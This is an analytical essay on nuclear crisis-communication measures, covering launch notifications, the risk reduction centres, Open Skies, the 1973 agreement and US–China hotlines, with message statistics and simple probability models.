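Before 1988 a government could test a long-range missile over its own territory without giving any notice. INCSEA required governments to warn ships and aircraft of hazards in advance, but they did not have to say that the hazard was a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of some launches from land and none from submarines, but the United States never ratified it.

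Reagan proposed in 1982 that the United States and the Soviet Union announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Negotiators wrote similar procedures into the draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which was not signed until 1991. In May 1988 the United States suggested agreeing on the notices separately. As it had with the hotline in 1963, the Soviet Union accepted a small measure without waiting for a larger treaty, and the two governments signed the agreement on 31 May at the Moscow summit.

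The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* lists the fields required in a launch notice. The entries below illustrate them with a recent Russian test. Meduza's *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka* (2026) reports that Russia launched a solid-fuel missile from the Plesetsk Cosmodrome, in the country's north-west, and that its training warheads came down at the Kura range on the Kamchatka Peninsula. Notices are confidential, so the entries are invented and assume a launch on 28 August, the day Meduza published the report.

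| Field | Possible entry | What the United States can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time of notice | 26 August, at least 24 hours before the launch | When its own centre received the notice |
| Planned date | 27 August | When its satellites detect the heat of the rocket's exhaust |
| Launch area | Plesetsk | Where the exhaust appears |
| Impact area | A circle of 50 km radius around a point on the Kura range | Where the missile is heading, from satellite and radar tracking |

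A notice is valid for four days counting from the planned launch date, so this one would cover a launch on 28 August even though the planned date was the 27th. The government doesn't have to send a correction if bad weather delays the launch within that period or if it cancels the launch. This saves messages, but the recipient cannot tell a cancelled launch from a delayed one.

The sender also decides how large to make the impact area. A circle with a radius of 50 km covers about 7,900 square kilometres, and a radius of 500 km makes the area a hundred times larger. Even the larger circle would fall well short of North America, so a vague notice is still enough to distinguish a test from an attack. For a launch from a submarine, the sender need only name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean. A quarter of the Pacific is roughly 40 million square kilometres, too large an area to help anyone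 find the submarine.

These choices limit what a notice reveals. The United States would detect the launch within minutes anyway, so Russia gives away little more than the date. It does not have to disclose the hour, the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test. When the two governments signed START in 1991, they added to the notices details of the radio signals that a missile transmits during a flight test, which helped each side monitor the other's missiles.

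American officers can use a launch notice without assuming that Moscow has good intentions, and a launch that matches the notice does not prove that it does. A missile that will land in Kamchatka does not endanger Washington, whatever Moscow is planning. If a second missile rises from a different place, or the first flies towards the North Pole, the notice does not cover it and American officers will treat it as unexplained.

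### Growth under later treaties

The 1987 agreement let the two governments add new kinds of notice whenever they signed a relevant agreement. They soon added notices for the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Under the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990), each also gives at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. The Soviet delegation had kept exercises out of the original list, but adding this one kind of notice later proved easier than settling the whole range at the start.

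According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet one in its first year. On the tenth anniversary, an American official gave a figure of 15,000 messages, in support of nearly 20 agreements. This could mean 15,000 in a single year, about eight times the first year's traffic, or 15,000 over the whole decade, an average of 1,500 a year.

The centre's director, Jody Daniel, supplied clearer figures for 2017 to 2022, with messages counted separately for each agreement. The table combines messages the American centre sent and received, and omits a few cyber, service and miscellaneous ones.

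| Agreement | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian strategic weapons, in force from 2011) | 2,207 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,643 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1,191 | 899 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1,001 | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 132 | 199 |
| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 46 | 180 |
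| Two treaties on nuclear explosions | 16 | 16 |
| INF Treaty | 12 | 0 |

Total traffic fell from about 6,300 messages to about 5,000, mainly because the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. By then the American centre was exchanging messages with more than fifty international partners besides Russia. It began handling notices about cyber incidents in 2013, and in 2021 the government renamed it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center.

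By these counts, most of the direct exchange with Russia depended on one treaty. In 2022 New START produced more than two thousand messages, while the two treaties on nuclear explosions produced sixteen. The other agreements in the table have many members, and most of their messages did not concern only Washington and Moscow. Launch notices under the 1988 agreement are not listed separately, so the New START figure may include some of them.

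### What stopped in 2023 and what remained in 2026

Russia kept sending New START notices throughout the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* records that Russia stopped exchanging data, notifications and missile-test signals. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping that Russia would resume, and then stopped too.

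Both governments undertook to continue launch notices separately, through the centres, under the 1988 agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, confirmed that year that technicians were still testing the channels with the United States. Russia had suspended the notices attached to limits on its weapons, a step it could use to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. Stopping launch notices would also have put pressure on Washington, but it would have made American officers more likely to misread a Russian test.

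New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits for another year, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally responded. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement Concerning the Expiration of the Russia-US New START Treaty* (2026) declared that the parties were no longer bound by any obligations under the treaty. Six days later, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but his pledge did not restore the notices that had let each side follow changes in the other's forces.

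The agreements of 1987 and 1988, and the one on exercises, have no expiry date. A government must give twelve months' written notice to leave any of them, and neither government had announced a withdrawal by late 2026. The centres therefore stayed open after the end of the treaty that had generated most of their direct traffic.

A dispute in August 2026 was further evidence that launch notices were continuing. The United States and forty other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were among the signatories, according to Vedomosti's *Более 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках баллистических ракет* (2026). They wanted each notice to include the missile class, launch area, time window and planned direction, as Govorit Moskva's *США и ещё 40 стран призвали заранее оповещать о запуске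 баллистических ракет* reports. They also complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific region had not followed normal practice.

Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the US appeal for notification of missile launches as legally unsound and muddled. But it added that the appeal was not addressed to Russia, which already gives the United States such notices on a reciprocal basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry was defending its own record, so its statement alone is not proof, although Washington would have had good reason to contradict a false claim.

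In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The same words appear in the preamble to the 1987 agreement, but they do not oblige any of the three governments to send a notice.

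### Whether routine traffic helps in a crisis

Supporters of the centres, including Gottemoeller and Zhukov, argue that daily use keeps a channel ready for emergencies. The equipment works, the operators know each other's procedures, and a message reaches the right offices without anyone having to decide whether to answer. Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she has a professional stake in the system, but she and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

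On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks, and the military link to Moscow through the Pentagon was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the nuclear risk reduction centre to tell Russia about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia." No treaty required the message. The centre could send it at once because its staff were already on duty.

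The message's effect is harder to judge. Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, later recalled that when she told Putin by telephone that American forces were going on alert, he said he already knew. He may have learned it from Armitage's message or from Russian intelligence. Relations were also fairly good, so the Russian government was not inclined to suspect the worst.

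Before launching a research rocket in January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian Foreign Ministry, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early-warning system. The officers detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering how to respond. Specialists dispute how close Russia came to launching its own missiles. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented the alarm. That seems likely, because the centre is in the Defence Ministry, but someone there would still have had to alert the warning officers.

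A missing notice becomes more alarming as notices become more reliable. Suppose an officer who detects a single launch puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, governments announce 98% of their tests, and 1% of attacks would happen to match a current notice. The chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 100,000 if the launch matches a notice, and rises to about 1 in 20 if it doesn't. With these invented figures, a lost notice makes a harmless test seem almost fifty times more likely to be an attack than it would if nobody sent notices. Because tests are far more common than attacks, the system still prevents many more alarms than it causes, but it needs to be very reliable.

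Critics can reply that the centres mostly carry paperwork and that governments bypass them when the stakes are high. Some evidence supports them. Of the roughly 33,000 messages the American centre handled between 2017 and 2022, only 76 were service or miscellaneous messages, the category that would include an unscheduled warning. Only 12 of these were in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and made veiled nuclear threats. When the United States wanted to warn Russia against using a nuclear weapon that November, it sent the CIA director, William Burns, to meet his Russian counterpart in Ankara.

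A duty officer sending fixed-format notices could hardly have done Burns's job, because the designers of the centres had left threats and bargaining to others, partly to meet the Pentagon's objection that a centre would slow down decisions. A fairer test is whether the notices still did their own, narrower work during the war, and on that the record is mixed. After Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on special duty in February 2022, the United States postponed a missile test, although it could have announced the launch through the centre. Officials evidently either thought that a notice might not be reassuring enough or wanted to show more restraint than a notice would.

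The loss of the New START notices weakens the argument that heavy traffic keeps the channel working. The link kept working after most messages stopped, because separate agreements still required it and the operators kept testing it. A test every two hours is about 4,400 a year, more than twice the number of New START notices in 2022. But a test checks only the equipment and the two operators, while a real notice also has to pass through translators and several government agencies, which is the stage where the 1995 failure happened.

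Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the nuclear powers hold joint exercises in crisis communication and agree on a special format for urgent messages, which the receiving system would flag immediately. The exercises would give people beyond the duty desk some of the practice that treaty notices used to provide. They would also require very little agreement about the danger, since the two sides could rehearse delivering a warning without deciding what it would be about.

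## Measures that stalled when they needed agreement about the threat

The hotline, INCSEA and the risk reduction centres lasted although Washington and Moscow never agreed about the danger. These three successes cannot show that the measures lasted because they required no such agreement. Measures that failed or achieved little are a better test. If a dispute about the threat caused a measure to fail, the measure should have worked without that dispute. Several probably would not have, because they also revealed too much or because the governments were quarrelling about something else.

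### Open Skies: photographs that could reassure or find targets

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange information about their armed forces and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. The plan, which became known as Open Skies, required Moscow to accept that secrecy was a main source of the danger and that openness would reduce it.

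Eisenhower explained the plan to the Soviet leaders at a buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only confirm the fragments each side's intelligence services already had. He wanted to cut armaments, but Eisenhower's plan would leave them as they were and might even let them grow. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would have paid a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

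The Americans spent the next eight months trying to make the offer more attractive. An American government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation, lists an outline plan in August and an offer in October to open American bases overseas to inspection. In December, two decades before the Helsinki conference, the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to Open Skies and a Soviet plan for ground inspection, which the chronology describes as "confidence building measures". According to the chronology, Washington suggested in March 1956 starting with a test strip in each country, 300 miles long and 100 miles wide. Moscow rejected that too.

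The strip would have covered about a third of one per cent of Soviet territory. If the Soviet leaders had objected only to losing particular secrets, they could have offered a strip with nothing important in it. Their refusal suggests that they also opposed inspection without disarmament, or feared that one strip would lead to demands for more.

Intrusiveness still explains much of the refusal. William Foster, who led the American delegation to the 1958 talks on surprise attack, described Soviet secrecy as "a very valuable military asset", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among John Foster Dulles, Department of State Officials*. He considered hiding missile bases equivalent to hardening them against attack. The United States was far more open, so it had less of this protection to lose.

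Intrusiveness and the dispute about the threat are hard to separate, because the harm from revealing a base depends on who might attack it. Both governments feared surprise attack, and the Soviet plan for ground inspection was meant to guard against it. But if the United States was going to be the attacker, photographs of Soviet airfields would help American bomber crews find their targets. Suspicion of American intentions therefore raised c, the cost of the measure in the earlier model. It would have been much lower if Khrushchev had trusted Eisenhower.

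Russia, the United States and other countries finally signed an Open Skies Treaty in 1992. By then the Cold War was over, and satellites had been photographing both countries for about thirty years. Moscow therefore had less to fear from the flights and less to hide, and it is unclear from the treaty which of these changes mattered more.

### The 1958 conference on surprise attack

In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. Scoville reports in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that they agreed on conclusions in under eight weeks. That autumn the two blocs sent experts back to Geneva to study surprise attack. American officials hoped to keep this meeting technical too, and the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) described it as "discussions (not negotiations)". But the CIA predicted in *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical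 Conference* (1958) that Moscow would use it to seek limits on the most threatening parts of Western military power.

The delegates met on 10 November and never agreed on an agenda. The Soviet side wanted to discuss foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces, while Foster wanted to discuss inspection techniques. In coverage of the opening session monitored by the CIA, Soviet media noted that Foster spoke of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, not "preventing" it. The difference mattered because inspectors might reduce the danger while all the weapons stayed in place, but Moscow held that only disarmament could remove it.

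The experts also disagreed about what a surprise attack would look like. Soviet experts broadly accepted that an attacker would have to concentrate ground forces first. They proposed inspections within 800 kilometres of the line dividing Europe. Measured from the border between the two German states, that distance reaches Normandy to the west but only roughly the Soviet frontier to the east. The Soviet experts refused to discuss long-range missiles at all. Two American generals who advised Dulles, the secretary of state, doubted that Soviet leaders believed this account of an attack. They suspected it was meant to keep inspectors away from the missiles.

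The conference adjourned on 18 December without setting a date to resume. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, told reporters that the West had turned it "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*. He said the Western delegations wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information.

The dispute about the threat stopped the talks because the experts could not choose what to inspect until they agreed on what might cause an attack, but the talks might have failed even without it. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the American delegation, later told Eisenhower that he had grown privately concerned about the inspection system his own side was promoting. It would have revealed how American striking forces were deployed and protected, and how ready they were. If it then failed to give warning,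 the Soviet Union would have gained a large net advantage. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he added that nobody had found a way to monitor missile-launching submarines. If the Soviet Union had accepted the Western agenda, the United States might have had to back away from its own proposals.

Kistiakowsky also said that the delegation's scientists and officers had come to think inspection would be useful only if the two sides combined it with limits on weapons. An inspector can take months to check whether a country has kept to an agreed number of aircraft, but has only minutes to warn of an attack. This reasoning brought the Americans closer to the Soviet view that inspection and disarmament belonged together. Foster could not explore that overlap in Geneva because his instructions confined him to technical and military questions.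 He told Dulles that the participants thought it useless to resume the talks on such a narrow basis.

The summer conference had an easier subject, because instruments can record the signals from an underground explosion and scientists can compare them without deciding which government is likely to cheat. Even so, the experts' agreement settled little. New American data soon showed that they had been too optimistic about how many earthquakes their instruments could identify, and the governments were still arguing about vetoes and whether a country could inspect itself.

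### The 1973 agreement and its two readings

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to reveal any secrets. It began with a Soviet proposal in 1972 that the two countries renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Washington objected because its plans for defending Western Europe depended on the threat to use them against a larger Soviet army. Moscow saw possible American use of nuclear weapons as the danger, while Washington and its allies believed that the threat of use prevented war.

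Kissinger did not want to rebuff Brezhnev, so he tried to make the proposal harmless. According to a British record of a meeting that August, published by the National Security Archive, he hoped talks on the Soviet demands could draw "their teeth". He also agreed with his British visitors that Moscow was still trying to change the world balance of power. In October he offered Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, a statement that the two countries intended to work towards binding obligations. Gromyko replied that this was weaker than a declaration they had already signed and amounted to justifying the use of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows Kissinger falling back on the needs of America's allies, who relied more heavily on nuclear weapons for their defence.

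Nixon and Brezhnev signed the final text of the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. They promised to avoid threatening or using force in circumstances that might endanger international peace. Under Article IV, the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" in situations that "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", including those that begin between other countries (Federation of American Scientists, 1973). Under Article VI, none of this affects alliance obligations or the right of self-defence (*Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, 1973).

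Kissinger told reporters the same day that there was "nothing self enforcing about this document" (*News Conference by Henry Kissinger (22 June 1973)*). When a reporter asked whether the condition about endangering peace left a large loophole, he replied that a government looking for an excuse to go to war would find one. He also said the agreement did not renounce nuclear war if prevention failed.

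Moscow presented it very differently. Kleiman (1973), in *The Real Question…Europe's Security*, reports that Soviet commentators ranked it first among some twenty agreements from the recent summits. Brezhnev spoke of a "special responsibility" that the two countries were taking on for world peace, which implied that Washington had accepted Moscow as an equal partner in managing crises. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said it "does not mean a hell of a lot".

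They also disagreed about China. Kissinger argued that a Soviet attack on China would be inconsistent with the agreement. Kleiman thought Moscow might claim that it could attack once it had informed or consulted Washington. West Germany worried that the United States would have to consult Moscow before defending its allies. After visiting Washington, its defence minister, Georg Leber, said he had been assured that any Eastern attack on a NATO member would invalidate the agreement. Fred Iklé, head of the American arms control agency, sent Kissinger a draft warning that unilateral Soviet activities concerning the agreement could lead to differences over its "meaning and purpose", according to a State Department document.

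The agreement was tested four months after it was signed, during the Arab–Israeli war. The hotline was working, and on 23 October Nixon had needed only 34 minutes to answer the complaint in Brezhnev's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973). The next night, Brezhnev's *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) contained a threat to act alone. Kissinger later recalled wanting to reject it in a way that "shocked the Soviets into abandoning the unilateral move", and the worldwide alert served that purpose. Consulting Moscow in advance would have weakened the shock. The allies complained to the American ambassador at NATO headquarters that they had received no notice either, according to Burr's *The October War and U.S. Policy* (2003).

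Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, heard about the alert on the radio. Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, recommended that Moscow invoke Article IV, demand the reasons for the alert and announce publicly that it had done so. He thought the White House was trying to distract attention from Israel's behaviour and the Watergate scandal, and he wanted to use the agreement partly to counter its propaganda.

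Brezhnev did not take the advice. In his reply of 25 October (Dobrynin 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*), he mentioned neither the alert nor the agreement. He said Moscow had sent seventy observers to Egypt and offered to cooperate with the American observers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* describes a Politburo debate in which Brezhnev suggested not responding to the alert at all. Restraint ended the confrontation, but the duty to consult played no visible part.

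In 1973 Washington ordered the alert, the step that most directly involved nuclear forces, before consulting Moscow. The two leaders did exchange messages, which could be defended as the urgent consultations that Article IV called for, but Washington and Moscow had exchanged such messages in 1967 without any duty to do so. Each government also had grounds to accuse the other of breaking the agreement. Nixon's reply to Brezhnev warned that unilateral Soviet action would violate Article II, the promise about the use of force, and Moscow could have objected to the alert under Article IV, as Dobrynin proposed. They had no way to decide who was right under the agreement, because it did not define a risk of nuclear conflict or name anyone to judge when one existed.

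Other pressures contributed to the poor result. Some European officials thought Brezhnev had taken advantage of Nixon's need for a successful summit during Watergate, so Washington may never have valued the text much. A Middle Eastern war in which each superpower supplied one side would have strained any agreement. Still, the dispute about the threat did most to shape the text. Kissinger and Gromyko could not agree on the particular question of whether either country might use nuclear weapons first, so they moved to a principle broad enough for both to sign, which is the reverse of the pattern Sunstein describes.

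### The joint warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share information about missile launches. Russia's network of warning satellites had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and its radars could mislead their operators. During the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, the radars could establish only that the rocket's altitude and speed resembled those of an American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT. Both countries would be safer if Russian officers could see that no attack was under way, even if the two governments disagreed about who was more likely to start a war.

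*The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (Steinbruner, 2001) describes the project's repeated delays. Talks stopped in spring 1999 because Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. They recovered enough to allow a trial at the end of the year, when both governments worried that computers would fail as the date changed to 2000. Eighteen Russian officers worked with American colleagues at an air force base in Colorado from 21 December to 16 January, and both sides reportedly got along well. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

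About three dozen American and Russian officers would have worked there. Each country would process its own sensor data and report when and where a missile was launched, its general type, direction, and estimated impact area and time, and whether there was one object or several. The Americans wanted to conceal how well their sensors worked, so they kept the figures coarse. For example, reports would give a missile's direction only to the nearest degree. Over 8,000 km, one degree shifts the point of impact by more than 100 km, so a Russian commander could not have identified the target base from this figure alone.

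The immediate obstacles to the missile warning centre had little to do with the threat. Fox News reported that in mid-2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction work. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. The new Bush administration was also reviewing everything it had inherited, and it wanted missile defences that Russia opposed. The building was reportedly empty when Bush and Putin first met in June 2001. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* later cited an American admiral who still blamed cost-sharing and liability, and the centre never opened.

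Two determined governments could have settled the tax bill. They did not, probably because the project had no powerful supporters and because other quarrels, over Yugoslavia and missile defence, left little goodwill. Those quarrels were partly about threats, since Russian planners feared that missile defences would help the United States strike first. But the successful trial suggests that officers could share launch data without resolving those quarrels. Choosing a joint building also created problems that the risk reduction centres had avoided by keeping separate offices.

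The centre might not have worked even if it had opened. Geoffrey Forden, an analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same seminar that Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense. They can check a notice of an American missile test with their own sensors, but the centre would have been most useful where those sensors could detect nothing.

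Suppose a Russian officer sees an ambiguous radar trace while the centre reports no American launch. The report provides no reassurance if the officer thinks an attacker would certainly falsify it. If the officer thinks an attacker trying to falsify it would succeed only half the time, the report roughly halves the estimated chance of attack. That chance might fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 on a quiet day, but in a crisis it might fall from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 19, which would still be alarming.

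Steinbruner worried about the same weakness and warned that a centre that seemed to work in normal times might fail in a confrontation. He proposed sharing the sensor output itself and the methods for interpreting it. That would have made deception harder, but the United States would have had to give up some of the secrecy it had designed the centre to protect. Forden preferred to help Russia repair its own warning system so that Russian officers would not have to trust American reports.

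### Seven measures compared

| Measure | Secrets revealed | Military freedom given up | Need for joint judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Many | Little | Low: each side interprets its own photographs | Moscow refused |
| Surprise attack conference, 1958 | Many, under the Western plans | Much, under the Soviet plans | High: what an attack would look like | Ended without agreement |
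| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | None | Much on paper, little in practice | High: when a nuclear risk exists | Signed, but little visible effect |
| Joint warning centre, 1998–2000 | Some | None | Moderate: whether to believe reports that are hard to check | Never opened |
| Hotline, 1963 | Almost none | None | None | Lasted, and leaders used it in crises |
| INCSEA, 1972 | Few | Some: harassment at sea | Low: whether a ship broke a rule | Lasted, and incidents fell |
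| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Few | None | Very low: whether an event must be notified | Lasted, with fewer notices after 2023 |

The dispute about the threat best explains the weakness of the 1973 agreement. It also stopped the 1958 conference, though secrecy would probably have stopped it later, and helped to make Open Skies unacceptable to Moscow. It explains little about why the joint warning centre stalled. A need for joint judgement cannot be the only reason measures fail, because Open Skies failed while requiring hardly any. Secrecy cannot be the only reason either, because the 1973 agreement was weak even though it revealed no secrets.

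The three measures that lasted were undemanding in every column. If the seven measures were a random sample and these demands had no effect, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three least demanding were also the three that lasted. But the seven are well-known cases, not a random sample, and anyone who rates how demanding they were already knows which ones succeeded. They are not independent either, since the same two governments were involved in all of them and learned from one to the next.

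In other cases, low demands were neither necessary for an agreement nor enough to produce one. The Soviet Union accepted the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which let foreign inspectors into military areas and gave the host state no right to refuse them. In 1983 the Pentagon suggested a direct link between the two military commands. The link would have revealed very little, but Moscow showed hardly any interest. One well-documented success is enough to establish that rivals can adopt a useful measure without agreeing about the threat, but seven selected cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often this happens.

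## Why US–China crisis channels have often gone unanswered

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the American defense secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a telephone link that their ministries had agreed to set up in 2008. Wei refused the call, although American officials understood the link to be meant for this kind of event.

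Answering the call would have revealed no secrets and limited no weapons. The link was as undemanding as the Moscow hotline, and China had agreed to it freely. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, find that over a quarter of a century Beijing has repeatedly negotiated crisis channels with Washington but rarely used them in a crisis.

### Channels built since 1998

| Channel | Purpose | Procedure | Known use |
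|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line, 1998 | Let the two presidents talk quickly | A secure telephone line | Reportedly first used in May 1998, over nuclear tests in South Asia |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Discuss safety at sea and in the air above it | Yearly meetings and working groups, with no emergency link | A special meeting after the 2001 collision; China cancelled talks in 2022; met in Shanghai in November 2026 |
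| Defence Telephone Link, 2008 | Connect defence ministers and senior officers | One side requests a call and the other accepts or declines; video added in 2015 | China accepted a call in autumn 2020 and declined one in February 2023 |
| Memorandum on notification, 2014 | Tell the other side about major military activities | Non-binding notices, some of them over the Defence Telephone Link | Little public record |
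| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 | Set rules of behaviour for ships and, from 2015, aircraft | Non-binding rules, which officers review under the maritime agreement | Most recent review in November 2026 |

Several of these channels followed disputes. Talks on the leaders' line began after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996. The Defence Telephone Link took years to negotiate, and China agreed to it after a year in which it destroyed a satellite in a weapons test and refused to let American warships shelter from a storm in Hong Kong. In 2014 the two governments concluded both memoranda even though the United States had indicted Chinese military hackers and China had walked out of a working group on cybersecurity. They added a hotline on cybercrime in 2016 and a working group on crisis communications in 2020.

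INCSEA set rules from the start and used a yearly review to enforce them. The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China also brings officers together every year, but the two countries held meetings for sixteen years before they had any agreed rules to review.

### Three calls and the wait for an answer

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office. President Clinton tried to telephone the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, who refused to take the call until 14 May. China also suspended military contacts with the United States.

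On 1 April 2001 a Chinese J-8 fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, telephoned the Foreign Ministry, which took twelve hours to answer. China held the crew for eleven days. The presidents had a direct line by then, but they did not speak until the crew had gone home.

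During the balloon episode of 2023, Beijing explicitly declined to talk through the defence channel. Its Defence Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The two countries' defence ministers did not have a substantive talk until April 2024, more than fourteen months later. But the American secretary of state met China's senior foreign policy official in Munich two weeks after the United States shot down the balloon, so Beijing was refusing military contact while keeping diplomatic channels open.

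Freeman and McFarland describe two more failures. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, acknowledged the American crew's radio messages asking for it back, and then ignored them. Neither side seems to have tried the Defence Telephone Link. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. China also cancelled calls between regional commanders, talks between the defence ministries and the maritime safety meetings, according to a Taiwanese commentary, yam News' *東海、台海、南海緊張升溫* (2026). The Biden administration wanted a framework for competition "with an eye toward coexistence" (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), and for more than a year it kept asking Beijing to answer its calls.

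The success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Milley spoke to his counterpart over the Defence Telephone Link and assured him that no attack was coming.

These cases probably make the record look worse than it is. American officials have a reason to tell reporters when a call goes unanswered, while a call that settles something may stay secret. The public learned of Milley's call almost a year later, from a book. But the record is still bad enough to matter. In the model used earlier, a link that the other side answers one time in five has a fifth of its expected benefit. The worried government's gain would fall from 20 units to 4, still more than the link's cost of 0.5, but the sceptic's gain would fall from 1 to 0.2, which is less than the cost.

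American officials can infer much less from Beijing's silence than they could have from Moscow's, because Beijing has stayed silent in crises when it was not preparing to attack. Kosygin normally replied to Johnson within about an hour, so a long silence from Moscow would have been alarming. Officials who know Beijing's record are less likely to panic when it doesn't answer, but they also have no way to tell a routine refusal from a dangerous one.

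### Seatbelts for speeders

American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, and Beijing wants them to leave. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders regard hotlines and codes of conduct as seatbelts for speeders, because these measures would make the operations safer for the Americans and so encourage more of them. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1975 that drivers with real seatbelts took more risks because they felt protected. Later researchers mostly found that the added risk-taking offset only a small part of the safety gain.

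The objection that safety agreements encourage more surveillance flights cannot rest on the risk of accidents alone. Suppose the United States flies 1,000 surveillance missions a year near China, and an agreement halves the risk of a clash on each flight. If the United States responds by flying 1,200 missions, the yearly risk of a clash still falls by 40%. It would have to double its flights to cancel the benefit.

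But Beijing also objects to the flights on which nothing goes wrong. Suppose it loses 0.01 units in secrets and prestige from each extra flight, or 2 units a year from 200 more flights. If a clash could lose it 10,000 units, Beijing gains from the agreement only if it thinks the yearly chance of a clash is above 0.05%. A government that thinks the chance is lower, or resents the flights more, would sensibly refuse.

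The published counts reflect the same difference over what the danger is. The Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power counted more than 180 coercive and risky interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the entire previous decade. A Beijing research group led by Hu Bo of Peking University instead counted the American flights, and found about 1,000 reconnaissance sorties over the South China Sea in 2023.

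American commanders said in 2024 that risky interceptions had become less frequent after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. If Chinese pilots can fly more carefully when their leaders want better relations, much of the earlier risk was probably Chinese policy. The risk is valuable to Beijing partly because an American crew that fears a collision may keep further away, and this benefit is the advantage term b in the model.

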